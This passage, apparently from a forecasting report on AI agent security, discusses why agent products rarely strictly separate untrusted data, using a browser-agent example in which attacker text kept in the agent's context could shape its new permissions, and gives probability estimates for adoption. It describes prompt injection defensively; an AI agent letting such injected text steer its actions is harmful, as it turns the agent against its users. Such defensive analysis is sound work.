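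None of the 21 products surveyed in April 2026 strictly separated untrusted data, and doing so prevents the open-ended work for which many people buy agents. The rules are also hard to write for tasks that keep changing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on entry 745 in a project's issue list. A tight rule would let the agent only open that entry and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the entry, the agent needs different permissions. The safe way to choose them is to first clear everything the agent has read, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If it keeps its context, text from an attacker could influence the new rules.

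Research could solve this problem sooner than past progress suggests, particularly if AI systems do much of the research. The 10% chance for 2030 takes this possibility into account. More robust models tend to slow adoption, because they make it harder to show customers what they would gain from restrictive safeguards.

Narrow products are more likely to adopt strict separation. An agent that pays invoices from approved suppliers follows much the same steps each time and can lose a company a lot of money if it goes wrong. There is perhaps a 55% chance that, by the end of 2028, a major vendor will sell an agent for payments or similar work with strict separation on by default. This would add very little to the share in the table, because such agents account for few of the sessions people start.
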